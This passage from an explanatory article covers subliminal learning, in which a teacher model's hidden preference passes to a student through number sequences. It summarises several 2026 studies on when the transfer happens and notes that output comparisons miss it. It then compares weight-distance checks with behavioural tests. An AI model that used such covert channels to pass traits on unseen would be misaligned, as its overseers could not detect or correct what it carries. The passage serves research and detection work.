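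Identical weights aren't sufficient for transfer either. Early in Pythia's pretraining, a preference transferred only weakly between two copies of the same checkpoint, although the teachers had fully learned it. Transfer rose sharply later in pretraining. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that teacher and student need the same internal links between a preference and its side effects, and that these links require a shared starting point unless training builds them regardless. The results from Tang and colleagues suggest that training does build some of them.

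Part of the signal is also visible in the outputs. Tang and colleagues generated random number sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Comparing output distributions would detect a difference in how often numbers appear, but it wouldn't reveal that the numbers carry a preference for an animal.

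Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and usually disappeared when the system prompt at testing differed from the one in training. But Tang and colleagues found it in a much smaller model with all the weights trained. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Choosing a teacher with a different base model therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

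### Cost and noise

Computing Euclidean distance takes about three arithmetic operations per weight: a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. Running a language model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so running two models takes about four. Measuring the distance between two seven-billion-parameter models therefore takes less arithmetic than comparing their outputs on a single token. Spectral norms take more computation than Euclidean distance, but they can also be computed without any text.

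The distance between weights also has no sampling error. It is exactly zero for identical weights, even if the programs that run them produce different outputs. Comparing weights takes less computation and is more conclusive than any test of behaviour for checking that a download is intact or that a training run left certain layers frozen. However, it requires access to both sets of weights, which companies that offer a model only as an online service don't provide, and the two models must have matrices of the same shape.
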